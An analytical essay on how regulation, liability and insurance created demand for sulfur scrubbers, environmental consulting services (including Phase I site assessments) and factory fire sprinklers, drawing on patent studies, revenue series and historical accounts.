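The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to a market for power-plant scrubbers, as it did for car catalysts. Coal contains sulfur, so burning it makes sulfur dioxide, a gas that irritates the eyes, nose and throat and causes acid rain. In the most common scrubber design, the smoke passes through a tower where nozzles spray it with limestone and water. The gas dissolves in the spray and reacts to form a wet waste, which some plants turn into gypsum and sell for wallboard. According to *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004), these "wet" scrubbers make up about 86% of the world market and can remove 98–99% of the sulfur dioxide. Cheaper "dry" scrubbers spray lime into the hot smoke and leave a powder, but they usually remove less of the gas.

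### Why power companies did not buy scrubbers

In 1976 a scrubber for a standard 500-megawatt plant cost $254 per kilowatt of capacity in 1997 dollars, or about $127 million. Most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to people who don't own the plant, so s is close to zero for the buyer. A tall chimney protects the neighbours for less money by spreading the gas over a wider area.

*Alignment and Misalignment of Technology Push and Regulatory Pull* (Hart and Kallas, 2010) gives other reasons why power companies held back from buying scrubbers. American utilities were mostly local monopolies whose prices the state controlled, so no cleaner rival could take their customers, and the utilities couldn't be sure that officials would let them recover the cost through their rates. They also had little reason to pay for research, because proof that scrubbers worked would strengthen the case for requiring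 them. Scrubber makers had more reason to do the research, but they had to avoid annoying the utilities, which were their customers.

Power stations in London used scrubbers as early as 1926, but American power plants had only three commercial units in operation in 1971.

### Patents and laws

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, tried to work out what changed this. They asked the patent examiner for sulfur controls which categories he searched, and found 2,681 relevant patents issued between 1887 and 1997. A keyword search of titles and abstracts gave a more precise set of 1,237 patents issued between 1975 and 1996. They dated each patent by its filing date and compared the counts with nine federal actions and four decades of public research spending. They also interviewed experts, studied the papers from a government-funded conference that began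 in 1973, and tracked the cost and performance of scrubbers.

| Federal action | What it meant for power plants | Invention and sales |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of 1955 and 1963 | Research money, almost no enforcement | At most four patents a year |
| Air Quality Act, 1967 | States to set air standards; drafts had included national ones | Patenting began to rise |
| Clean Air Act, 1970, and standard for new plants, 1971 | National air standards; a limit that new plants could meet with scrubbers or low-sulfur coal | At least 76 patents a year after 1970; scrubber makers rose from one to sixteen during the decade |
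| Amendments of 1977 and new standard, 1979 | New plants to remove 70–90% of the sulfur dioxide | Patents peaked in 1978 and 1979; sales grew less than expected |
| Failed bill, 1987 | Would have led to cheaper scrubbers on existing plants | Patents peaked in 1988 |
| Amendments of 1990 | A national cap with tradable permits | Patents peaked in 1992; sales again fell short |

The 1987 bill never became law, but the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed strongly supported the idea that the prospect of it drove the 1988 peak. This is unusually direct evidence that anticipated regulation can produce invention. Relying on a future law was also risky for the inventors. Many had worked on dry scrubbers and other cheap devices that would remove a moderate share of the sulfur, and the law that passed in 1990 eliminated the large market they expected.

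In regressions by Taylor and colleagues, enacted laws and the 1987 bill accounted for 64% of the variation in patenting in the keyword set and 39% in the longer series. Public research spending accounted for 4% in the longer series and almost none in the keyword set. Their paper *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (2005) concludes that regulation and the anticipation of it stimulated invention, and that public research money appears to have been less effective.

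That gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers chose the years in which each law's influence switched on and off, which gave the laws more room to fit the data. Patents also undercount what public research achieved, because findings from EPA-funded research generally went into the public domain. Makers then patented their improvements on those findings, as Hart and Kallas describe. Taylor and colleagues themselves call an EPA-funded test site, at a plant run by the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, key to the scrubbers now used worldwide.

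The research money was also tied to regulation. It peaked in fiscal 1975, when the EPA was trying to prove that scrubbers worked. Utilities had sued over the 1971 standard, arguing that nobody had adequately demonstrated the technology. Hart and Kallas also report that utilities paid for advertisements showing Washington covered in scrubber sludge.

Still, the federal government had funded research since 1955, and by 1971 there were only three commercial scrubbers. Patents might miss some useful research, but a large number of scrubbers would have been easy to see. Hart and Kallas, who give the research programme more credit, also conclude that regulation is necessary to cut emissions and that research money can make those cuts cheaper.

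### Growth under the standards

By the early 2000s, scrubbers cleaned the smoke from about 90,000 megawatts of American coal-fired capacity, roughly 30% of the total, according to Rubin and colleagues. Japan, the first country to impose strict limits, installed the first modern full-sized scrubbers at its power plants in the late 1960s. Germany did little until 1983, when concern about dying forests led it to require scrubbers on all large existing coal-fired plants. Scrubber capacity there then grew rapidly. Rubin and colleagues find that growth in each country followed national rules strict enough to require or encourage scrubbers.

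The German rule applied to old plants, whereas the American standard of 1979 covered new plants and those that had undergone major changes. Many American utilities avoided buying scrubbers by keeping old plants running. American companies that had started making scrubbers in the 1970s had disappointing sales at home in the 1980s and sold to Europe instead.

Minerals hardened inside the first scrubbers, and crews sometimes shut a unit down after a few days to clear the blockage with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Operators gradually learned the chemistry, and utilities began to hire or train specialists. Taylor and colleagues studied 88 American plants that had run limestone scrubbers for at least twelve years, and found that running costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with scrubbing doubled. The cost of building a scrubber to do the same job halved over about twenty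 years. Most of those improvements came before 1990, from operating scrubbers that utilities had bought because of the law.

A mandate can therefore lead to a much better safety product. But cheaper scrubbers still didn't give utilities a private reason to buy them.

### What inventors improved

The requirement also influenced which features inventors worked on. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001) matched patents with federal survey data on coal-fired plants from 1985 to 1997. After some exclusions, the data covered 180 scrubbers and included each one's start date, sulfur dioxide removal rate and operating cost. For each scrubber, Popp estimated the stock of useful knowledge available when the plant installed it. Each patent added to that stock gradually as its ideas spread, then counted for less as it went out of date.

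Patents from before 1990 cut scrubbers' running costs but had no measurable effect on how much sulfur dioxide they removed. An average patent saved $4,077 a year at a scrubber that started up four years later. Inventors were producing about 70 patents a year, so one year's patents together saved each new scrubber roughly $290,000 annually, compared with a typical running cost of $3.05 million. Patents from the 1990s also cut running costs, and each year's patents raised the share of sulfur dioxide removed by about 1.6 percentage points.

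This pattern fits the incentives in the rules. Most new plants under the 1979 standard had to remove 90% of their sulfur dioxide. An owner gained nothing by removing 95%, but saved money if the scrubber was cheaper to run. In Popp's sample, 18 of the 41 scrubbers installed under that standard removed exactly 90%, and only seven removed more. Most of those that removed less were at plants burning low-sulfur coal, for which the law required only 70%. If utilities had valued clean air for its own sake, more of them would probably have removed more than the minimum.

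Nineteen of the 26 scrubbers that started up in the 1990s removed at least 95% of the sulfur dioxide. By then, an owner could sell a permit for each extra ton removed, so these high removal rates are evidence of a new financial incentive created by law, not of voluntary demand.

Taylor and colleagues found that the best scrubbers could already remove 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, which seems to conflict with Popp's result. Makers could probably build these scrubbers before most plant owners had any reason to order them. To test whether the older patents had just taken a long time to spread, Popp let their effect peak 17 years after they were granted, and still found almost no effect on removal.

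### Permits and low-sulfur coal

The 1990 amendments dropped the requirement that new plants scrub 90% of their emissions and capped the country's total instead. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide they released, and from 2000 the system covered most of the rest. The government gave out the permits, and companies could trade them or save them for later. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't.

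A scrubber was now worth the price of the permits it saved a utility. Suppose a scrubber would remove 90% of the 50,000 tons a plant emits each year, for $13.5 million a year, or $300 per ton removed. If permits cost $350 a ton, the scrubber saves $15.75 million of permits and is worth buying. If they cost $100, it saves only $4.5 million, and the utility does better to buy permits.

Early forecasts put the price of allowances at $250 to $350 a ton in the scheme's first years. The price soon fell to about $100, and at times lower. One large reason was coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, which contains little sulfur and lies close to the surface. Congress had deregulated the railroads for other reasons, and *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) describes the resulting savings as an unanticipated source of the scheme's low cost. An employee of a southern utility told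 Grover (*The "advancedness" of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, 2012) that the company had been paying $65 a ton for deep-mined coal, while Wyoming coal cost $5 at the mine and $25 to ship. Wyoming coal had less energy per ton but was still far cheaper per unit of energy.

Most utilities that could switch fuels did. Popp cites an estimate that switching fuels produced 54.9% of the reduction in 1995 and scrubbers produced 45.1%. Grover examined more than 16,000 compliance declarations that plant operators made to the government between 1996 and 2005, and found that fewer than 2% named a new scrubber. Both figures can be true because a few scrubbers on very dirty plants can remove a great deal of sulfur, while hundreds of other plants comply using cheaper coal and permits. A scrubber maker's sales depend on how many plants buy, and most plants didn't need a scrubber.

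Even the 45.1% overstates how well scrubbers competed, because the law gave bonus permits to utilities that installed equipment able to remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide. Many utilities that bought scrubbers regretted it once low-sulfur coal became cheap. Others used low-sulfur coal and saved permits to delay buying scrubbers. An employee who had worked on one utility's response to the law told Grover that its executives wanted "a strategy to delay capital spending" while the technology matured. According to Berkeley Lab, the government laboratory where Taylor later worked, another study by Taylor found that low permit prices led to significant cancellations of clean-technology investments.

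Carmakers had done something similar in 1964, when they met California's limits without the independents' devices. A mandate for an outcome creates a market for whatever meets it most cheaply. The companies that profited from the 1990 law included mines and railroads. The 1979 standard was far better for scrubber makers because nearly every new coal plant needed scrubbers, but it made cutting sulfur more expensive than necessary. Its supporters were partly trying to protect miners of high-sulfur coal, whose customers might otherwise have switched suppliers.

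### How much demand was voluntary

Patents are weak evidence about buyers. Inventors file them hoping to sell something, but a filing doesn't show whether the expected customer would buy willingly or only to comply with a law. Patents also vary enormously in value, and most are worth little. Inventors can lose interest in a mature product that still sells well. Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* (2018) argues that permit schemes have produced little invention mainly because the technologies were already available. That is plausible for scrubbers, which were efficient and reliable by 1989.

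Inventors can respond to a law before it passes, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder. If the "before" period ends in 1967, when national standards first looked likely, rather than in 1970, the conclusion hardly changes, since inventors were filing at most four patents a year before then. The fall in patenting after 1990 is harder to interpret because some of the earlier patents were a response to the 1987 bill, which would have created a larger market for scrubbers than the law that followed. Comparing the 1990s with the earlier peak in patenting makes permit trading look worse for invention than a comparison with an ordinary year would.

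Popp's plant data put a rough upper limit of 13% on the share of scrubbers bought voluntarily. Of the 180 scrubbers Popp analyzed, 33 were on plants too old for the federal standards for new plants, but states and cities also had rules, and all but 12 of the 180 plants faced some limit on their sulfur dioxide emissions. Popp had excluded another 13 scrubbers from the original 193, some because they removed too little and others because they were installed more than three years before their current rules. Counting these 13 and the other 12 as voluntary gives the 13% limit. The true share is probably much lower, because some of the 25 likely faced other rules or expected new ones.

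The 1990 law replaced one sulfur rule with another, so it can't show what utilities would do with no rule at all. India is now closer to that test, because in 2025 it exempted most of its coal-fired plants from installing scrubbers. *Most sulphur dioxide around Delhi comes from coal plants* (Das, 2026) reports an analysis by the research group CREA, which found that exempted plants were the source of most of the sulfur dioxide around the capital. One would expect this if few of those plants had chosen to install and run scrubbers, but the analysis measured pollution, not scrubber orders. In September 2026 India's Supreme Court told a petitioner seeking scrubbers at power plants to take the case to the National Green Tribunal, the country's environmental court (Hindustan Times, *Approach NGT with plea on installation of FGD systems*, 2026).

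## Environmental consulting

Environmental consultants mostly sell knowledge, such as what is in the soil, what a new road would do to a wetland, or whether a factory is breaking the terms of its permit. The trade was new in 1972, when Steven Davis, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, couldn't find work until a friend suggested "these new environmental consulting houses", as Davis recalls in Environmental Business Journal's *Environmental Industry Outlook 2026* (2026). Congress had just begun to pass the laws that would give those firms most of their work.

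### What the firms sell

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Approving a private project can count as such an action. A company that wants to lay a pipeline across federal land may therefore pay consultants to survey the route and draft much of the statement.

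Later laws created other kinds of work. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit to discharge waste into rivers or to fill many wetlands, and consultants prepare the applications. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976 governs hazardous waste and landfills, so consultants design landfill liners and test the groundwater beneath them. The Superfund law of 1980 provides for the cleanup of old dumps and makes certain companies pay. Consultants investigate those sites and design the cleanups.

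| Service | Law behind it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | NEPA, 1970 | The statement, from the federal agency |
| Permit application | Clean Water Act, 1972 | The permit |
| Landfill design and groundwater tests | RCRA, 1976 | A landfill that meets the standard |
| Cleanup investigation and design | Superfund, 1980 | The cleanup, where regulators order one |
| Site assessment before buying land | Superfund, 1980 | Nothing, but owners may be liable without it |
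| Compliance audit | All of these | Usually nothing, but violations bring penalties |

Companies can do much of this with their own staff, just as the carmakers met California's 1966 limits without buying the independents' devices. *The Massachusetts Environmental Industry* (Diener, Terkla and Cooke, 2000) lists customers' growing experience with compliance among the reasons that sales slowed in the 1990s. Audits are a more voluntary purchase, but they can pay for themselves because the EPA has had a policy since 1995 of reducing penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them.

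Government writes the rules and is also one of environmental consultants' biggest customers. Diener and colleagues interviewed executives at 16 Massachusetts firms. The three with sales of $100 million or more earned 60–85% of their revenue from the public sector, while the seven smallest earned at least 65% from private clients. A law requiring an agency to clean up its land doesn't guarantee consultants a sale, because the work still needs funding. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *As Environmentalism Evolves, So Do Business Opportunities* reported that the Defense Department was diverting money from military base cleanup to the American mission in Bosnia.

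### Revenue since 1980

Companies paid environmental consultants more than $12 billion in 1990, up from $1 billion in 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Environmental Consulting Grows by Leaps and Bounds*. Spending grew by an average of about 28% a year. The figures came from Environmental Business Journal, a newsletter whose publisher, Environmental Business International, has supplied most of the industry's statistics since.

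The table compares the publisher's series with a narrower official one. The figures for 1990 to 2006 come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Environmental Industry—Revenues and Employment, by Industry Segment* (2008), which reprints the publisher's data. Those from 2010 come from Environmental Business Journal's *Environmental Consulting & Engineering 2024* (2024) and combine American firms' revenue at home and abroad. The right-hand column is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Environmental Consulting Services* (2024), which starts in 1998 and leaves out most engineering.

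| Year | Consulting and engineering, trade estimate ($ billion) | Consulting only, official survey ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 1 | – |
| 1990 | 12.5 | – |
| 1995 | 15.5 | – |
| 2000 | 17.4 | 5.6 |
| 2006 | 23.5 | 9.2 |
| 2010 | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| 2016 | 30.1 | 15.2 |
| 2019 | 35.0 | 17.2 |
| 2022 | 40.1 | 20.7 |
| 2023 | 44.6 | – |
| 2024 | 49.0 (early estimate) | – |

Estimates of the industry's size vary widely. The Census Bureau put 1998 consulting revenue at $4.6 billion. *Survival of the Fittest?* (Fickes 1999) quotes two other estimates for that year: $3 billion from the research firm Environmental Information, and $19 billion from the investment banker Paul Zofnass, who thought that perhaps a quarter of it was construction work. Estimates also differ for the wider environmental industry, which includes rubbish collection and water supply. For 1995 the trade estimate was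 $189.2 billion, but an official survey announced by the EPA found only $102.8 billion.

Growth rates within one series are safer evidence than levels, provided they cover the same thing. The whole environmental industry grew by 1.6% in 1998, according to Diener and colleagues, and consulting and engineering grew by 11% in 2023. Comparing these rates doesn't measure recovery, because the 1998 figure mostly covers utilities, waste and equipment. The 2023 figure also includes several percentage points of general inflation.

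### The Phase I site assessment

Between 1942 and 1953, a chemical company buried thousands of tons of waste at Love Canal in New York State, then sold the land to the local school board. Homes went up nearby, and in 1978 the state began moving families out. According to Swagel's *Environmental Service*, nobody before Love Canal routinely thought to test land they owned or wanted to buy. Today most buyers of commercial property in the United States order an environmental assessment first, though no general law requires it.

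Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, two years after the Love Canal evacuations. It makes the present owner of contaminated land liable for cleaning it up, even if someone else did the dumping long before. Owners can be liable without having been careless, and where the harm can't be divided, a court can make one owner pay the entire bill. The original law excused owners for harm caused solely by a third party, but generally not if they had a contract with that party, and a deed of sale could count as a contract.

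In 1986 Congress created a defence against liability for buyers who could show that they had made "all appropriate inquiry" into a property's past before the purchase and had no reason to know of the contamination. But Congress didn't specify what the inquiry should involve beyond good commercial or customary practice, so buyers had to guess what a judge would accept.

Lenders had the same worry. Maryland Bank & Trust had lent $335,000 against a farm that its owner had used as a dump, and it took over the land when the loan went bad. The EPA cleaned up the site for about $550,000, and in 1986 a federal court ruled that the bank was liable as the owner. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable even without foreclosing, if it had enough influence over how the borrower handled waste. Banks began to demand an assessment before lending.

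Buyers and lenders now needed a report that everyone would recognise as adequate. ASTM, an American body that publishes technical standards, issued one in 1993, and consultants still work to its successors. A consultant following the standard

- searches government records of spills, storage tanks and waste sites on the property and nearby;
- traces earlier uses through old aerial photographs, street directories and the maps that fire insurers once drew of American towns;
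- walks over the site and looks at the neighbouring land;
- interviews owners, occupants and local officials;
- writes a report naming any signs of likely contamination.

This stage does not include soil or water sampling. If the report shows, for example, that a dry cleaner once stood on the plot, the buyer may pay for a Phase II investigation, which includes sampling.

The early defence protected only buyers who had found no contamination, which gave a buyer set on a property some reason to prefer a shallow report. In 2002 Congress extended protection to buyers who knew about contamination, as long as they had first inquired properly and then took reasonable steps to stop it doing further harm. It also told the EPA to define a proper inquiry. The agency's rule, which took effect in 2006, lets buyers use the ASTM method and requires them to update key parts of the work that are more than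 180 days old at the time of purchase.

The government defined the assessment in detail and gave it legal value, but left the purchase optional. That can be enough to create demand. Suppose the buyer of a warehouse faces a 1% chance of contamination that would cost $1 million to clean up, and an assessment would let them avoid that cost in eight out of ten such cases. The assessment would save $8,000 on average, so it would be worth buying for $3,000. Without Superfund, the same contamination might only reduce the land's value by $200,000. The assessment would then save $1,600 on average, which is less than its price.

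Lenders ask for environmental assessments even when they gain little from them, because the borrower usually pays. In 1996 Congress removed much of the legal threat that had alarmed banks, by protecting lenders that hold a mortgage without running the property and those that foreclose and then try to sell promptly. Banks went on asking for assessments. They still had reason to, because contamination can ruin both a borrower and the value of the land behind the loan. Some of the demand also comes from government requirements. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that guarantees loans, requires environmental checks, and so do the government-backed companies that buy mortgages on blocks of flats.

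Buyers don't file these reports with any agency, so there is no official count of them. They are probably a small part of the industry's income. If buyers ordered 250,000 a year at $3,000 each, they would spend $750 million, which is less than 4% of the consulting revenue that the Census Bureau recorded for 2022. Winston & Strawn's *Slow Growth in Revenues for Environmental Consulting Firms* warned corporate deal lawyers that consultants short of growth might shift from pre-purchase checks to better-paid cleanup and construction management. But assessments often lead to that better-paid work, which the $750 million leaves out.

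Buyers also order more checks than the Superfund liability defence requires. The assessment standard does not cover asbestos, radon or mould inside a building, but many clients have consultants check for them anyway. They do this mainly to avoid a bad purchase, so that part of the demand could survive without Superfund. Demand for the core assessment would probably shrink a good deal. AI audits might sell in a similar way if courts gave them comparable weight.

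### When regulators eased off

Four periods of looser regulation offer a rough test of how much of the industry's revenue depends on enforcement.

President Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, took office in 1981, cut the agency's budget and brought fewer cases against polluters before resigning in March 1983. Consultants' revenue grew 28% a year over the decade, but that rate comes from two estimates ten years apart, which can't show whether business slumped under Gorsuch. Any slump did no lasting damage. Congress tightened the hazardous waste law in 1984 and Superfund in 1986, and Diener and colleagues date the environmental industry's last rapid growth, of 10–15% a year, to the five years that followed.

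Records for the 1990s are much better. The environmental industry as a whole grew by 15% in 1989, 10% in 1990 and only 2% in 1991, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Environmental Business Sees Slower Growth* (1992). A recession explains some of that drop, but growth stayed low after the economy recovered. Consulting and engineering revenue rose by 24% between 1990 and 1995, and by 12% over the next five years. Consumer prices rose by about 17% and 13% over the same periods, so consulting and engineering revenue didn't grow in real terms in the second half of the decade.

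Consultants could point to specific rules that had stopped producing work. Strict standards under RCRA had forced nearly 5,000 of the country's 8,000 landfills to close, Fickes reports, and a burst of new construction followed. By 1999 there was plenty of landfill space, and about half of municipal landfills had received some relief from the liner and drainage requirements. Regulators had also begun to base cleanup targets on the risk at each site. An analyst at Environmental Information estimated that this change could shrink the potential market for dealing with leaking underground tanks by as much as $13 billion. Consultants had themselves argued for the risk-based approach, and Michael McLaughlin of the consultancy SCS Engineers said they had less work now that regulators were starting to accept it.

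Executives also told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that weak government enforcement had held back cleanup work, and one chief executive summed up polluters' strategy as "Stall, litigate, study". The EPA was facing a budget cut of about 15% that year. Waste360's *Researchers Discover Environmental Consulting Firms Decline* (1997) reports that 38% of environmental consulting firms in the EPA's northwestern region closed between Environmental Information's 1994 and 1996 surveys. Small firms suffered most, and most of those that closed had been in business for more than seven years, so they weren't only failed start-ups.

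Venture capital for the environmental industry also fell, from over $200 million in 1990 to $30 million in 1996, Diener and colleagues report. The Environmental Law Institute's *Research and Development Practices in the Environmental Technology Industry* (1997), based on interviews with managers at 45 equipment makers, found that companies in air and water pollution control spent only about 3% of their revenue on research. It suggested that one cause might be unpredictable regulation, which pushed companies to adapt old products rather than invest in new ones.

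Maxwell (2008), a consultant who advised on mergers in the industry, disputes in *Greener Pastures Ahead* that demand had collapsed. Maxwell blames overcapacity, arguing that the boom had drawn in too many firms and that prices fell until enough of them closed. Maxwell also thinks that the health of the economy affects environmental spending more than which party holds power. The revenue figures partly support this, since total sales never fell over the decade as a whole. But the firms had hired for growth of 20% or more, and they were left with overcapacity when that growth stopped, largely because new rules stopped coming.

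The easing also hurt some services more than others. Cleanup contractors' revenue rose by only 2% between 1998 and 2000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Remediation Services* (2024), while consulting revenue in the Bureau's narrow series rose by 22%. Property and construction were booming. In California, billings at the firms in the Orange County Business Journal's *Environmental Consultants Ride Building Surge* rose by 16% in 1999, and the head of one firm attributed its growth to construction. New buildings need permits, and buyers want site assessments, whether or not the EPA is pursuing old polluters.

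President Trump's first term is a milder case. The administration set out to cut environmental rules, yet consulting and engineering revenue grew by 4–6% a year from 2017 to 2019, up from 1–2% a year over the previous three years. Since 2010, revenue in the trade series has fallen only in 2013 and in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Winston & Strawn attributed the weakness in 2013 and 2014 partly to oil and gas prices.

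The rollback of 2025–26 has gone much further. In 2025 the White House rescinded the government-wide regulations on environmental impact statements, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a statement must cover. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) lists the repeal of the finding behind federal climate rules, looser limits on industrial chemicals such as ethylene oxide, and a blanket exemption from species protections for oil drillers in the Gulf. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency as retreating from its role of protecting clean air and water.

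Consultants' revenue has kept rising. In a small survey reported in Informed Infrastructure's *What the Tea Leaves Tell Us About the A/E Industry Outlook*, environmental consulting firms' net revenue grew by 13.0% in 2025. Grogan (2026), in *A/E Industry Follows National Economy in Growth Slowdown*, reports growth of 4.0% for architecture and engineering firms as a whole. The firms in Environmental Business Journal's survey forecast growth of 6% or 7% for 2026 and 2027. IBISWorld's *Environmental Consulting in the US* forecasts only 2.5% growth in 2026, which would probably be a fall after inflation. Some investors are still confident. In December 2025 the engineering group WSP paid $3.3 billion for TRC, one of the oldest American environmental consultancies, according to Environmental Business Journal's *EBJ Awards 2025 & Executive Review* (2026), though TRC's work for power companies was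 a large part of its appeal.

Business at Davis's own firm in Boston was down about 20% in the first quarter of 2026. But Davis said federal deregulation had had little effect on the firm, because Massachusetts had left its own rules largely unchanged. The state's push for more housing was bringing in work.

Other sources of demand have outlasted the change in Washington. One is PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals found in drinking water. The EPA has proposed letting some water systems wait until 2031 to meet the federal limits, but Vertical IQ's *Environmental Consulting Services* (2026) notes that they will need the time to test, plan and build. It also notes that the agency announced nearly $1 billion in May to help states deal with such contaminants. The EPA has kept two of the chemicals on Superfund's list of hazardous substances, so landowners are still liable for them. Data centre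 developers also need help with permits for water, wetlands and air quality.

Vertical IQ also reports that sulfur dioxide emissions from American power plants rose in 2025 as coal generation jumped by 13%, and that an analysis of EPA data by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, indicated that some plants had run their existing pollution controls less. Turning off a scrubber saves a plant owner money immediately. Demand for consulting is less sensitive to any one government's enforcement, because a company that skips a site assessment may face the costs many years later, under a different administration.

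None of this tests consulting without mandates, because Congress has not repealed NEPA, the Clean Water Act, RCRA or Superfund, the states run their own programmes, and many projects under way in 2026 began under the older rules. Law360's *Top 4 Enviro Policies To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026* (2026) still listed efforts to speed up construction, through new rules and in Congress, as undecided. If they succeed, consultants could lose some work on each project but get more projects.

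### Work that no law requires

The best-known voluntary product is certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems published in 1996. It requires an organisation to identify how it affects the environment, set objectives, assign responsibility, check its progress and correct what goes wrong. The organisation must also commit to obeying the law, but the standard sets no limits on pollution. An outside auditor certifies that the system meets the standard, and consultants help clients prepare for the audit.

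A good part of that demand came from customers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain certification within a few years. No law required it, but suppliers had little more choice than if one had, because they wanted to keep two of the largest customers in their industry, whatever they thought of the system.

Sustainability consulting, such as measuring a company's carbon emissions or drafting its environmental report, grew quickly in the early 2020s. Environmental Business Journal listed this voluntary work as one cause of the industry's double-digit growth in 2022 and 2023, the first consecutive years of such growth since the late 1980s, but warned that it might not last. Companies also bought much of this advice because they expected regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within a month and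 stopped defending it in court in 2025. The European Union adopted a much wider reporting law in 2022, then began to delay and narrow it in 2025. Companies that hired advisers before these reversals were often preparing for rules that never applied to them.

Liability also drives some of the demand for this advice. Kegan Brown, a lawyer at Lowenstein Sandler, told the journal in 2024 that companies were facing more consumer fraud claims over words like "sustainable" and "green", which makes it worth paying someone to check them. Brown also described agencies asking companies for "voluntary" cleanup work while implying that those who refused could expect closer scrutiny. An invoice for that work would make it look voluntary despite the pressure from agencies.

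*Environmental Consulting Services*, a market summary, attributes about 75% of American consulting revenue to environmental assessment. Voluntary purchases, such as sustainability advice and ISO 14001 work, would mostly have to fit into the remaining quarter, along with cleanup planning and ordinary compliance advice. The voluntary share is therefore roughly a quarter at most, and a tenth seems a fairer guess. Purchases driven by liability, such as Phase I reports, would add to that, but the summary's assessment category combines them with studies that a permit requires. The required work is probably the larger part, since executives interviewed by Diener and colleagues said that private clients were acting mainly to comply with existing regulations, even when enforcement and public pressure had weakened.

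The voluntary demand that depends least on customers or expected rules is for advice about harm to the client itself. Davis says that many clients now consider climate risk when they choose and design sites, and a developer whose building floods bears much of the loss. Cities have similar reasons to pay. After Hurricane Helene left about 156,000 people around Asheville, North Carolina, without drinkable water for seven weeks in 2024, the federal government paid for a temporary treatment system at one of the city's reservoirs. Asheville is now designing permanent pretreatment plants to protect its supply from future storms, according to Weston Solutions, the engineering firm that helped build the temporary system.

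## Fire sprinklers in factories and public buildings

Environmental consultants' most dependable source of work that the law doesn't require is advising clients about harm to the clients themselves, and factory sprinklers protect owners from the same kind of harm. American mill owners began buying sprinklers in the 1870s, decades before building codes required them. By 1900, nearly every mill insured by one large group of insurers had them. In hotels and theatres, where the people most at risk don't own the building, sprinklers stayed uncommon until fatal fires led to new laws.

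### Parmelee's piano factory

From the 1850s, some New England mills had perforated pipes along their ceilings. In a fire, someone had to find and open the right valve, which released water over the whole floor. *Automatic Sprinkler Protection* (Dana, 1919), a handbook by the manager of an insurers' bureau, describes several failures. At the Border City Mill in Fall River, Massachusetts, in 1877, workers opened the valve but no water came because someone had left a second valve shut. The loss was $398,000.

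An automatic sprinkler opens by itself in a fire. Pipes below the ceiling hold water under pressure, with a small nozzle, or head, about every ten feet. Solder holds a plug or valve in each head shut. The usual solder is a mixture of bismuth, lead, cadmium and tin that melts at about 165°F (74°C). When hot air from a fire collects under the ceiling and melts the solder, the water forces the head open, strikes a metal plate and scatters over the floor. Only the heads near the fire open.

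Henry Parmelee owned a piano factory in New Haven, Connecticut. Insurance rates rose steeply after the great fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872, and Dana reports that Parmelee looked for protection that would justify a lower rate. His first idea depended on a string that would burn through, but a local pipe fitter named Foskett pointed out that heat would be a better trigger than flame and made him a head with a soldered cap. Parmelee patented his sprinkler in 1874 and installed it in his own factory, which made him the first customer for a practical automatic sprinkler.

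Frederick Grinnell, president of the Providence Steam and Gas Pipe Company in Rhode Island, turned the device into a business. His company already fitted perforated pipes in mills. According to Incendia Consulting's *A History Of Sprinkler Development*, it began to sell and install Parmelee's heads in 1878, and about 200,000 were installed over the next few years. Water in the pipe touched the solder in these heads and kept it cool, which delayed their opening. In 1882 Grinnell introduced a head that kept the solder away from the water and seated the valve on a thin flexible plate, so that higher pressure closed it more tightly. In Dana's record of fires up to 1885, the average loss was $262 with Parmelee's heads and $112 with Grinnell's.

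### Insurers that belonged to the mill owners

Many ordinary insurers were unwilling to insure cotton mills. *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) reports that around 1850 the president of a prosperous Boston company said it did not insure them "against loss by fire at any rate". Mill owners had already begun to insure each other in 1835, when Zachariah Allen and his associates founded the first factory mutual in Providence. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who pay a premium in advance and get back part of whatever the company doesn't spend. If losses exceeded the fund, the early mutuals could demand up to five times the premium from each member, so every owner had a direct financial interest in preventing fires at the other members' mills.

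While the mutuals were small, the owners knew one another and could judge who was careful. According to Hagley, an American library of business history, they needed a more formal way to select members as they grew. Edward Atkinson became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878 and found that sprinklers had attracted almost no attention there. Company officers visited each mill about once a year. Over the next few years Atkinson and his colleagues built a system that worked like this:

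1. Inspectors visited each mill every quarter, and the mutuals shared the cost.
2. The company sorted mills into ten classes and compared each class's losses with its premiums. Losses had taken more than 60% of the premiums in one class and 10% in another.
3. It raised rates for the worst classes and cancelled policies where owners would not bring a mill up to standard.
4. It told owners which equipment to install, and its engineers tested that equipment.
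5. Fewer losses meant lower premiums or larger refunds for the members.

From 1880 Atkinson pressed for sprinklers in every mill. Factories were getting larger and their machines faster, and he feared that fire losses would bankrupt the mutuals. Some of his fellow insurers doubted sprinklers and two opposed them, but he told them that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance "cost what it might". By his account, more than half of the installation was done in ten years and all of it in twenty.

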